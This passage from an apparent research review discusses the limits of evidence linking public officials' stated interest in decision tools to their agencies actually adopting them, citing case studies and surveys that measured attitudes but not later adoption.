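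The cases also leave out most officials who liked an idea but never acted on it. All three agencies had already built a tool, so these cases cannot show how often interest leads to a built tool. Oregon's three unbuilt tools are known only because a reporter was asking about a fourth.

No study appears to have recorded what a group of officials first said about a tool and then followed what their agency did. Huang and colleagues measured support again after a simulation, and Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their intentions right after a video, but neither checked whether agencies adopted the tools. Johnston and colleagues recorded what 13 Los Angeles policymakers thought in advance, but different people would now probably decide on any matching tool.
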